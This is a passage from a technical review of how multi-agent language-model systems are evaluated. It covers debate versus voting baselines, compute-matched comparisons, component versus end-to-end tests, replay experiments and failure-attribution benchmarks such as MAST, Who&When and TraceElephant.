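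*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies this split to an experiment from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The debate ended with a majority vote. The voting baseline took the majority of the five original answers, before any agent had read another's.

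A single agent averaged 67.0%, the vote 74.7% and the debate that followed 71.5%. The vote added 7.6 points (before rounding) without any communication between agents, and the debate then lost 3.1 of them. Comparing the debate only with the single agent would show a 4.5-point gain and hide this loss. Longer debates did worse. With Qwen, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

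Almost all of the 3.1-point loss comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. On simple arithmetic, for example, Qwen scored 99% with voting and 76% with debate. On the other five benchmarks, voting and debate scored equally well on average.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer some weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds weight to each answer it saw. If every agent starts with a 60% chance of being right, then on average 60% of the answers it reads are right, and its expected chance after reading them is still 60%. A process whose expected value stays the same in this way is called a martingale. Voting, however, improves on the individual agents. On a two-option question, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority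 is right 68% of the time.

In this model, agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them. But an agent that can recognise a better argument will move towards the right answer more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, so their proof applies to debate without that change.

### Which baselines can support a claim

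PACE tracks six resources: thinking tokens (those a model generates while reasoning before it answers), total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see any results. PACE also sorts single-agent baselines into four categories.

| Category | Single-agent baseline | What the comparison measures |
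|---|---|---|
| A | One plain attempt | Computation and coordination together |
| B | Several samples combined without communication, such as a vote | Whether the team beats repeated sampling, with no guarantee of equal cost |
| C | An agent with the same budget or cap for a stated resource | Whether the team does better under that limit |
| D | An agent tested across a range of budgets | Whether the team beats a single agent at the team's own cost |

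The categories describe designs and do not rank them. A comparison can show that a multi-agent team outperforms a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resources. If the baseline used no more than the team and scored at least as well, the comparison rules out a gain. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because a baseline that lost with fewer resources might have won with more computation.

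The vote in Choi and colleagues' experiment used only the debate's opening answers, so it always took less compute than the debate. It matched or beat the two-round debate in 8 of the 14 pairings of model and benchmark, which rules out a gain from debate in those pairings. Debate scored higher in the other six, but that could be due to its extra compute rather than coordination.

To find a baseline large enough to support a gain, researchers can estimate how many single-agent samples cost as many tokens as a debate. For K agents that each answer in T rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the number is

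k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, and the prompt makes up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the agents make 10 calls, each costing as much as one sample. In the second round, each of the five agents also reads four messages. These 20 messages cost half a sample each, or 10 samples in all. The debate therefore costs as much as 20 single-agent samples, four times as many as a vote of five.

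A third round raises the number to 35, or to 52.5 if agents reread every message from every earlier round. The formula assumes answers of equal length, so measured token counts are better when available.

Voting works for short answers but not for a program or a report, because no two drafts are identical. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which one more model call reads several independent drafts and chooses or combines them. This baseline is a very small multi-agent system, so comparing a larger system with it shows whether the extra agents add anything. Both sides should also have the same checking tools, so if a team's reviewer can run the tests, the single agent should be able to run them too.

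In the earlier hypothetical example, the team solved 62 out of 100 tasks and the single agent solved 58. Suppose the single agent solves 61 when it can use the team's token budget to revise its own work. Three points of the team's four-point lead then come from extra computation and one from coordination. If the standard deviation between runs is again 3.3 points, an experiment needs 171 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, compared with 11 for a four-point difference. A comparison at equal token budgets can therefore miss a small benefit from coordination if it uses few runs.

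### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies compared teams with both a plain attempt and a sampled baseline, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat the plain attempt in 123 of these pairs, but in 53 of the 123 the gain disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 gains had been clearly larger than chance variation, so most were doubtful even against the plain attempt.

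In the remaining 70 cases, the team also beat the sampled baseline. Where the baseline cost less than the team, this doesn't prove that coordination helped.

Across eight of the studies, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines and did not outscore them in 74% of comparisons. In the ninth study, which compared systems at roughly similar cost, teams scored 2.0 points higher, but the study contributed only two configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule about cost to all 516 configurations and found that 356 were not ahead of a suitable baseline, 51 were ahead and 109 were undetermined.

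Some of these teams gained nothing from their extra computation. In the comparisons that included a single plain attempt, teams scored an average of 3.2 points lower than that attempt.

The studies are not a fair sample of the field. Six of the nine were designed to question the benefits of multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The statistical model's 95% prediction interval for a new study also includes results in which teams outperform single agents.

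### Shared and divided evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds, answering 56.7% correctly and using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote of 16 independent samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 in its favour, so debate could still have a modest benefit.

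A mixture-of-agents system, in which a model combines drafts from several agents, scored 7.2 points below voting at the same token cost, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.8 points below.

All the agents in that test saw the same question, so none had facts that the others lacked. A second test, Hidden Profile, divided the evidence among five agents, who had to choose one of four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six criteria that favoured the right one.

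| Method on Hidden Profile | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30 samples, each with part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate between agents with part of the evidence each | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting by 17 points at nearly equal cost, but this gap is not strong evidence for communication. Random guessing would score 25%. Voting did badly because most agents preferred the wrong candidate, so adding votes only made the wrong choice more certain. Debate seems to have helped mainly by disrupting that majority, since irrelevant messages worked at least as well. Only 6% of the questions had every agent mention all of its private criteria.

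Developers who can give one agent all the evidence should try that before they build a team. Sometimes they can't, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated company, where each agent has its own permissions. The fair baseline is then a vote among agents with the same partial evidence, and the report should include the score from guessing.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and required linking several facts, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The single agent could use the whole token budget on one line of reasoning. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, several workers shared the budget, and a final agent combined their results.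 Tran and Kiela also tested debate and three other team designs.

The table gives average accuracy over four models and both benchmarks.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

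With a cap of 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point at the two largest caps. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate beat the plain single agent by 3 to 5 points at every cap from 500 upwards. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question before answering cut debate's lead to 3 points or less.

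Systems given the same cap on thinking tokens may use different amounts. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about half as many thinking tokens as the sequential team. It still correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, compared with 72 for the reverse. McNemar's test gives 13.3, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Because the single agent also did less thinking, this result is stronger evidence against a gain for the sequential team in this setting than it would have been with equal use. The caps did not cover prompts or final answers, so the comparison does not show how the two would perform at equal total cost.

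Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from that context. A result called the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Messages written from a document can lose facts from it but cannot add any. An ideal reader of the full context will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

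The argument applies only when one agent has the entire context and uses it perfectly, and when all the messages come from that context. It does not cover a team whose members look up new facts or hold private ones. Real models also use their context imperfectly. Writing out its reasoning often improves a model's answer even though this adds no new facts, and messages between agents could help in the same way. Experiments are needed to determine whether they help more than the same amount of computation inside one agent.

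To test what happens when a single agent cannot use its context well, Tran and Kiela damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B in four ways and compared the single agent with the sequential team. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the team was clearly ahead. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not, and the single agent kept at least a small lead even at the highest levels of damage. Dividing the work may therefore help agents cope with badly corrupted material, but the experiment does not show that it helps with long documents in general.

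### Which tasks gain from a team

Questions with short answers leave out much of what agents do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require tools or repeated actions. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, the agents debate directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct debate. The study tested eight or nine models per benchmark, for a total of 260 configurations.

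The table lists changes relative to the single agent's average. On Finance Agent, for example, the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralised team scored 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 81% in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
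| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The traces suggest why finance and planning differ so much. In the finance tasks, one agent could study company filings while others examined the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could see both at once. The team spent much of its effort on messages.

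It is less clear how much of the finance gain comes from coordination, because the independent team, whose agents never communicated, gained about 20 of the 28 points. Kim, Gu and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens between systems. But they also report that hybrid teams had almost the same success rate as single agents (45.2% against 46.6%) and only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The two statements cannot both be true for the same token count. The average hybrid run also took 44.3 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

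If the teams used more tokens, their losses on planning and software repair are still evidence against using teams for those tasks, because the single agents did better with fewer tokens. The teams' gain on finance would need another test, in which a single agent has as many tokens as the team.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. On WorkBench, however, single agents averaged 62.9% and the decentralised team still did better.

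The 45% threshold comes from dividing one estimate from a statistical model (0.040) by another (0.236) and converting the result to a score. The 95% interval for the first estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold is very uncertain. When the researchers accounted for the similarity of results within each benchmark, they no longer treated the effect behind the threshold as confirmed.

Chance also makes such a rule look better than it is. Each of the 16 pairings used only 20 tasks, so a lucky run can push a single agent's score above 45%, which tends to make the teams look worse by comparison. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. A developer could use it to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

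### Other reasons to use several agents

Teams of agents can save time when parts of the work do not depend on each other. Suppose a report needs five searches of two minutes each and one minute to combine the results. A single agent working in sequence takes 11 minutes, while five agents searching at once take three, with about the same total computation. If each search needs the result of the one before, the team saves no time.

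Coordination can also use up the time that agents save by working in parallel. In Shu and colleagues' travel tests, customers waited about twice as long for the team as for the single agent. A fair test of speed should also let the single agent make parallel tool calls, since it may be able to run five searches at once without other agents.

Several agents with separate histories can together handle more material than fits into one model's context. However, each agent must compress its findings into a message, which may omit details the others need. A useful baseline is one agent that reads the material in parts and keeps notes, because it can also handle more material than fits into its context.

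Mixing models that make different mistakes might also help teams, but the evidence is weak so far. In a small test on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama and Qwen models and found that their errors overlapped less, but voting improved by only 0.3 points.

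### Money, time and the mix of tasks

Comparing systems at equal token counts helps explain why a team does better, but a buyer cares about money and waiting time. In a hypothetical case, a single agent might use 50,000 tokens of a model that costs $10 per million, for $0.50 in total. A team of small models might use four times as many tokens at $1 per million and cost $0.20. If the team gives the better result for the money, a buyer can choose it without knowing whether coordination or cheaper computation is responsible.

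Prices can also differ between input and output tokens, and between new text and text the provider has stored from an earlier call. Harnesses may count tokens differently too. A cost report should therefore list each kind of token separately, with the prices used and the date.

A time limit can determine the result of a comparison before a cost limit does. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested one, three, five and seven agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks solved rose from 29.6% with one agent to 34.8% with five, then fell to 31.5% with seven. Five agents wrote about 2.4 times as many tokens as one, and seven wrote about 4.2 times as many. Timeouts rose from about 3 per run with one agent to 50 with seven. The agents worked mostly in sequence, so each added agent made the process longer, and a longer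 time limit might have changed the ranking.

Sander and colleagues had no single agent with the larger teams' token budget, so their results cannot separate the effects of coordination from those of extra computation. The results are still more useful to a buyer than accuracy scores alone because they include token use. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano, for example, going from one agent to seven raised the share of solved tasks by less than one percentage point and more than quadrupled the tokens used.

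Average token counts also depend on the tasks in the test. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, analysed a competition in which agents handled industrial maintenance. Agents used about 35,000 tokens per task on time-series data, such as sensor readings, and about 244,000 per task on work orders. A system would therefore average about 77,000 tokens per task on a test with 80% time-series and 20% work-order tasks, and about 202,000 if the proportions were reversed. Comparing results from these two tests could make one system seem to need 2.6 times as many tokens as an identical one.

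Token use on the cheaper time-series tasks also varied most between submissions. Patel and colleagues warn that a ranking weighted by token cost could give these tasks too much influence and measure prompt tuning more than ability. They also found that coordinating several agents added a roughly fixed delay, which token counts don't measure. Reporting results by task type, with both elapsed time and token use, lets buyers recalculate the average for their own mix of work.

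Reports should also include the cost of finding a good team. Developers may try many team designs and publish only the best, but try only one design for the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs that had no real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% when the procedure accounted for the search.

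## Component tests and end-to-end tests

An equal-cost comparison can show that a team of agents is worth using, but not which agent to improve. Developers look for the weak part with component tests, which measure how well one part does its own job, for example how often a reviewer agent catches bugs. An end-to-end test measures whether the whole system completed the task.

Programmers make the same distinction between unit tests and integration tests. As Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, an integration test is closer to real use but doesn't show which part broke. A component test isolates one part but may not show how well the whole system works. For example, a reviewer can catch more bugs without the team solving more tasks, perhaps because the coder can't fix them.

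### Why component scores do not multiply

In a hypothetical pipeline, a planner writes a sound plan for 80 of 100 tasks. A coder, tested separately with sound plans for all 100, writes working code for 80. Multiplying the two scores predicts that the pipeline will solve 64 tasks. The true rate is

P(solved) = P(sound plan) × P(working code, given a sound plan) + P(flawed plan) × P(working code, given a flawed plan)

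which can be higher or lower than 64%.

Component errors are usually correlated, because a task that is hard for the planner is often hard for the coder too. If each fails on 20 of 100 tasks, the pipeline solves 80 when they fail on the same tasks and 60 when their failures don't overlap.

Later agents can repair errors or pass them on. A coder that completes the task despite a flawed plan a quarter of the time would add 5 tasks to the predicted 64. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that passed errors on, because its later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Errors can also persist in the files that agents share. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding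 agents repair several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5% when it started from the code left by earlier repairs.

One component's output also changes the input to others. The coder's component test used an expert's plans, and the real planner's sound plans may be vaguer. If the coder succeeds on 70% of those instead of 80%, the pipeline solves 56 tasks. Handoffs also add their own requirements. *MASLab* (2025) examined a multi-agent method called AgentVerse, running on a small model, and found that 57% of its failures on a mathematics benchmark were formatting errors, not wrong answers. A test of the model's mathematical ability would miss these failures.

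### A review of component replacements

Developers often improve a system by replacing one part, such as the tool selector or the rule for when to stop. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) maps 348 studies of such replacements. Of these, 222 measured the quality of the part's decisions, and 142 of the 222 also measured whether agents completed tasks. But even when a study reports both measurements, they don't always come from the same comparison.

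Zhang and Chang therefore read 94 individual records from 42 studies more closely. Only 33 compared task outcomes from running the old and new versions. Another 49 measured something narrower, such as whether the agent loaded the right skill, and 12 were diagnostics with no common comparison.

Of the 33 task comparisons, 14 included an interval or a significance test for the difference itself. Nine of these favoured the new part, one favoured the old part, three were inconclusive, and one showed only that the new part was not worse by more than a set margin. The other 19 had neither, and 13 of them favoured the new part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 13 of the 22 favourable results are due to chance.

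Some components scored higher on their own tests while the full system scored lower. One method, BoR, gives an agent a shortlist of tools that varies in length. When the list contained the right tool, the agent picked it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. But end-to-end accuracy fell from 73.3% with the fixed list to 71.7% with BoR. These figures would be consistent with BoR's shortlist containing the right tool for about 77% of queries, compared with 84% for the fixed list. Another method, SchemaRouter, chose the relevant data fields more accurately (0.75 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the share of correct answers fell from 0.71 to 0.56.

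The 94 records are not a representative sample of the field, because Zhang and Chang added some of them to check claims in their own drafts. Language models also helped code the records. Of the 33 task comparisons in the records, 14 report their uncertainty, but this proportion can't be generalized to the wider literature.

### Decision rules and their responses

Many components combine a rule that decides when to act with a response that follows. A reviewer's rule decides which drafts to send back, and the response determines what the coder then receives and may do. Zhang and Chang write μ(d, r) for the average task score with rule d and response r. If 0 marks the old version and 1 the new, the gain from replacing both is

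μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the rule with the new response in place, and the second is the effect of the response under the old rule.

In an invented example, a new rule sends back more of the faulty drafts than the old one. A new response gives the coder the failing test and the last working version, while the old response gave only a warning. The table shows how many of 100 tasks the team solves.

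| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50 | 54 |
| New rule | 51 | 62 |

With the old response, the new rule adds only 1 point, because the coder can do little with a warning. With the new response, it adds 8. Likewise, the new response adds 4 points with the old rule and 11 with the new one. Together, the two changes add 12 points, but there is no single correct way to divide that gain between them, because 7 of the points appear only when both are present.

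A developer who tried the new rule alone would probably discard it. A one-point effect would again take 171 runs of each version to detect reliably. With the same variation between runs, running each of the four combinations seven times, or 28 runs in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point interaction.

RestartSmart, one of the systems in the review, shows how much the response to a warning can matter. It warns when a coding agent seems likely to fail. The agent solved 66.6% of tasks without any intervention, 66.8% when restarted from scratch after a warning, and 71.8% when restarted with its earlier edits preserved. Someone who tested only the restart from scratch could have concluded that the warnings were useless.

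Interventions can also do harm. If a system fails on a share p of tasks, an intervention rescues a share r of those failures and spoils a share d of the successes, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Suppose a coder's first drafts solve 58 of 100 tasks, and the team solves 62 after review and revision. Those steps may have fixed four failing drafts and broken none, or fixed 16 and broken 12. In the second case, the developers could gain up to 12 tasks by stopping the coder from rewriting drafts that already work, whereas a reviewer that catches more bugs would not prevent those losses.

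### The Outcome Monitors experiments

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies tools that fail silently, for example by returning a negative price in the expected format. The monitor compares each tool result with patterns from normal runs. If the result breaks a pattern, the monitor adds a note that names the problem and lists tools that could help the agent recover. The agent decides what to do next. Across 80 workflows and four models, the monitor raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%.

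The old system never gave a warning, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from detecting the fault and how much came from the advice. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran further experiments on 57 other workflows with two models, or 114 runs per condition.

In one experiment, the agent received warnings in every run, with or without a list of recovery tools. It completed 43 of 114 runs with the list and 30 of 114 without it, a gain of 11.4 percentage points (95% interval: 2.6 to 20.2).

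Another experiment tested the timing of warnings against a placebo, which gave as many warnings as the detector, with the same text, but at other points in the workflow. Agents completed 33 runs with the detector's timing and 32 with the placebo's. The interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 6.1 points, so good timing could still add a few points. Zhang and Chang are more cautious and leave open a benefit of up to about 18 points, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect.

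The placebo used the same workflows that the detector had chosen, so the experiment did not test whether the detector picks the right ones. Testing this would require giving the same number of warnings in workflows chosen at random or by a simpler detector. Warning at every step led to 46 completed runs, more than the detector's 33, but it also showed the agent the recovery tools several times as often.

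The detector flagged 79.6% of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.4% of normal results, compared with 55% and 18% for a simpler detector that checked only the format of results. But agents completed 25 of 80 workflows with this detector and 21 with the simpler one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42).

Subtracting the 11.4-point gain from the original 17.2 does not give the detector's share, because the two experiments used different workflows and different rules for when to warn.

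Developers have good reason to adopt the whole package for faults like these. The evidence for improving the detector is much weaker than for improving the list of recovery tools.

### Perfect inputs and real inputs

Evaluators can test a component with perfect inputs or with whatever the rest of the system gives it. *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods to test agents that plan a literature search, find papers and write a report. Each of the 200 questions comes from a published paper. Experts supplied a plan, a list of sources and a set of true-or-false statements for checking the report.

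In the end-to-end mode, each stage works with the previous stage's output. In the isolated mode, the writing stage receives the expert plan and the correct sources. Google's research agent scored 59.9% for report accuracy in the end-to-end mode, while the model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% in the isolated mode. OpenAI's corresponding scores were 59.2% and 72.4%.

These gaps can't be attributed to poor planning and searching alone, because the two modes test different systems. The end-to-end scores come from commercial research products, and the isolated scores come from models without the rest of the product. To measure the effect of bad inputs, researchers could run one system repeatedly and correct one input at a time. If its reports improve when it receives the expert plan but still searches for itself, poor planning was part of the problem. If they improve only when it also receives the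 correct sources, the search is the first part to fix.

Testing a component only on perfect inputs also doesn't show how well it handles flawed ones. For example, one writing agent might score 80% with correct sources and 50% with the sources the search agent actually finds, while another scores 75% and 60%. The isolated test would favour the first writing agent, but the team would do better with the second.

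### Removing a part

In an ablation, researchers remove one part and run the system again. The result depends on which other parts remain. In the invented example with rules and responses, removing the new rule from the finished system lowers the score by 8 points, even though adding it to the old system raised the score by only 1.

Ablation can also make two useful parts look useless. If two reviewers catch the same bugs, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the bugs through. Developers who suspect such an overlap need to test the system with both parts removed. They also need repeated runs, since the diagnosis system's scores in *CausalOdyssey* changed even when researchers removed agents that could not have affected the scores.

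The choice of measure matters here as well. Zhang and Chang describe a simulation of faults spreading through a system, from the study Containing the Cascade. When the researchers removed the system's ability to return to an earlier checkpoint, it still contained 99.5% of faults, but its task success fell from 83.3% to 2.6%.

### Replay from a changed step

Ablation changes one part of the system for the whole run. To test a single message or decision, researchers can restore the run to the moment before it, change one thing and let the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that blaming a failure on something in an agent's history requires this kind of evidence.

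Researchers can correct an earlier error, insert one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or keep a message's content and change its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which the same wrong claim appeared either in a model's own reasoning or in another source, such as a user or a tool. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the source. An agent may therefore treat another agent's mistake differently from its own.

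A replay also needs a control in which nothing changes. If an agent has an even chance of success from step 12 onwards, about half the replays from that step will succeed without any correction. If eight of ten corrected replays succeeded and five of ten unchanged ones did, that would be weak evidence that the correction helped, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

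It is easy to restore the state incorrectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then restored each one five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and every copy matched the original once the researchers saved that too.

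Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed this error, nor would comparing final grades, because the grades never differed. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change the behaviour of real agents.

Editing the history may not be enough if the error also changed the environment. For example, if a bad instruction led an agent to delete a file, removing the instruction from the history doesn't restore the file, so the replay has to start before the deletion.

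### The MAST failure categories

Replays are slow and need a system that researchers can restart, so most studies of failure rely on reading traces. The best-known set of labels comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who analysed seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories:

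- System design issues include agents that ignore the task or their role, and systems that lack a clear stopping condition.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers agents that restart the conversation, drift from the task, withhold information or ignore what others tell them.
- Task verification failures occur when agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all.

These labels help developers describe failures consistently and notice recurring ones. They can also guide tests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using MAST as a checklist for deliberately inserting faults where one agent hands work to another, to see whether the system detects them.

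A label does not establish a cause, however. If 60% of failed runs had no proper check of the result, the missing check would be a more plausible cause if 10% of successful runs also lacked one than if 55% did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that MAST's own analysis frequently found verification failures in successful runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that agreement among annotators shows that other people can reproduce the labels, but not that the labels identify causes.

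The MAST categories also reflect the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, had no counterpart in that setting, while other failures arose only because the agents had separate owners or private information.

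### Who&When and automatic failure attribution

Failure attribution identifies the agent and the step responsible for a failure, rather than only its category. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the first widely used test of it, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest one.

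Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They judged each error from the logs, without correcting it and rerunning the system.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, in 53.5% of runs. Its best result for naming the exact step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

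The results were more useful in aggregate. In one hand-built system, all three prompting methods attributed the largest number of decisive errors to the same agent as the experts did. A developer could use these counts to decide which agent to examine first, even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

### Fuller traces

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes it impossible to attribute failures reliably in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent whose internal modules count as its components. The traces include every input, the agents' settings and the system's design, and researchers can rerun the systems.

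| Benchmark and information available | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The middle two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same runs and the same method. Full traces raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points for agents and 13 for steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 22% and 76%. The Who&When row comes from different runs and methods. It also averages results with and without access to the correct answer, whereas the TraceElephant rows all include the correct answer. With full traces but without the correct answer, accuracy was 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

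Rerunning the systems raised step-level accuracy by only three points, or about six more correct answers among the 220 runs, which could be chance. The evidence therefore better supports keeping complete traces, which also costs less than rerunning the systems.

Step-level accuracy is still harder to achieve than agent-level accuracy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a new method with better results on Who&When, but every method it compares still identifies steps much less accurately than agents. Part of this gap comes from how the two measures are defined. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a judge can name the right agent but choose the wrong step.

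### Whether one responsible step exists

Suppose a planner leaves out a requirement. The coder has the original request but doesn't notice the omission, and the reviewer approves the incomplete program. Correcting any one of these three errors would have prevented the failure.

Who&When would attribute the failure to the planner, whose error came first. TraceElephant would attribute it to the reviewer, because it chooses the point where failure became inevitable, and the run was still recoverable until the reviewer missed the error. A judge that named the planner would therefore be marked correct on Who&When and incorrect on TraceElephant.

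The definition of a decisive error is also ambiguous. Zhang, Yin and colleagues imagine correcting one step and then adjusting the later steps "to ensure correctness". If those adjustments include fixing unrelated mistakes, a harmless early slip could count as decisive. If they don't, a run with two separate fatal errors has no decisive error, because the run would still fail if only one were fixed.

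Real traces often contain many errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection called TRAIL in which annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore dropped the single answer. In each of 289 failed runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them and rewards a model for producing a similar ranking.

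On this measure, where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of a hand-built system, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On runs of automatically generated systems, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that models looked poor at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

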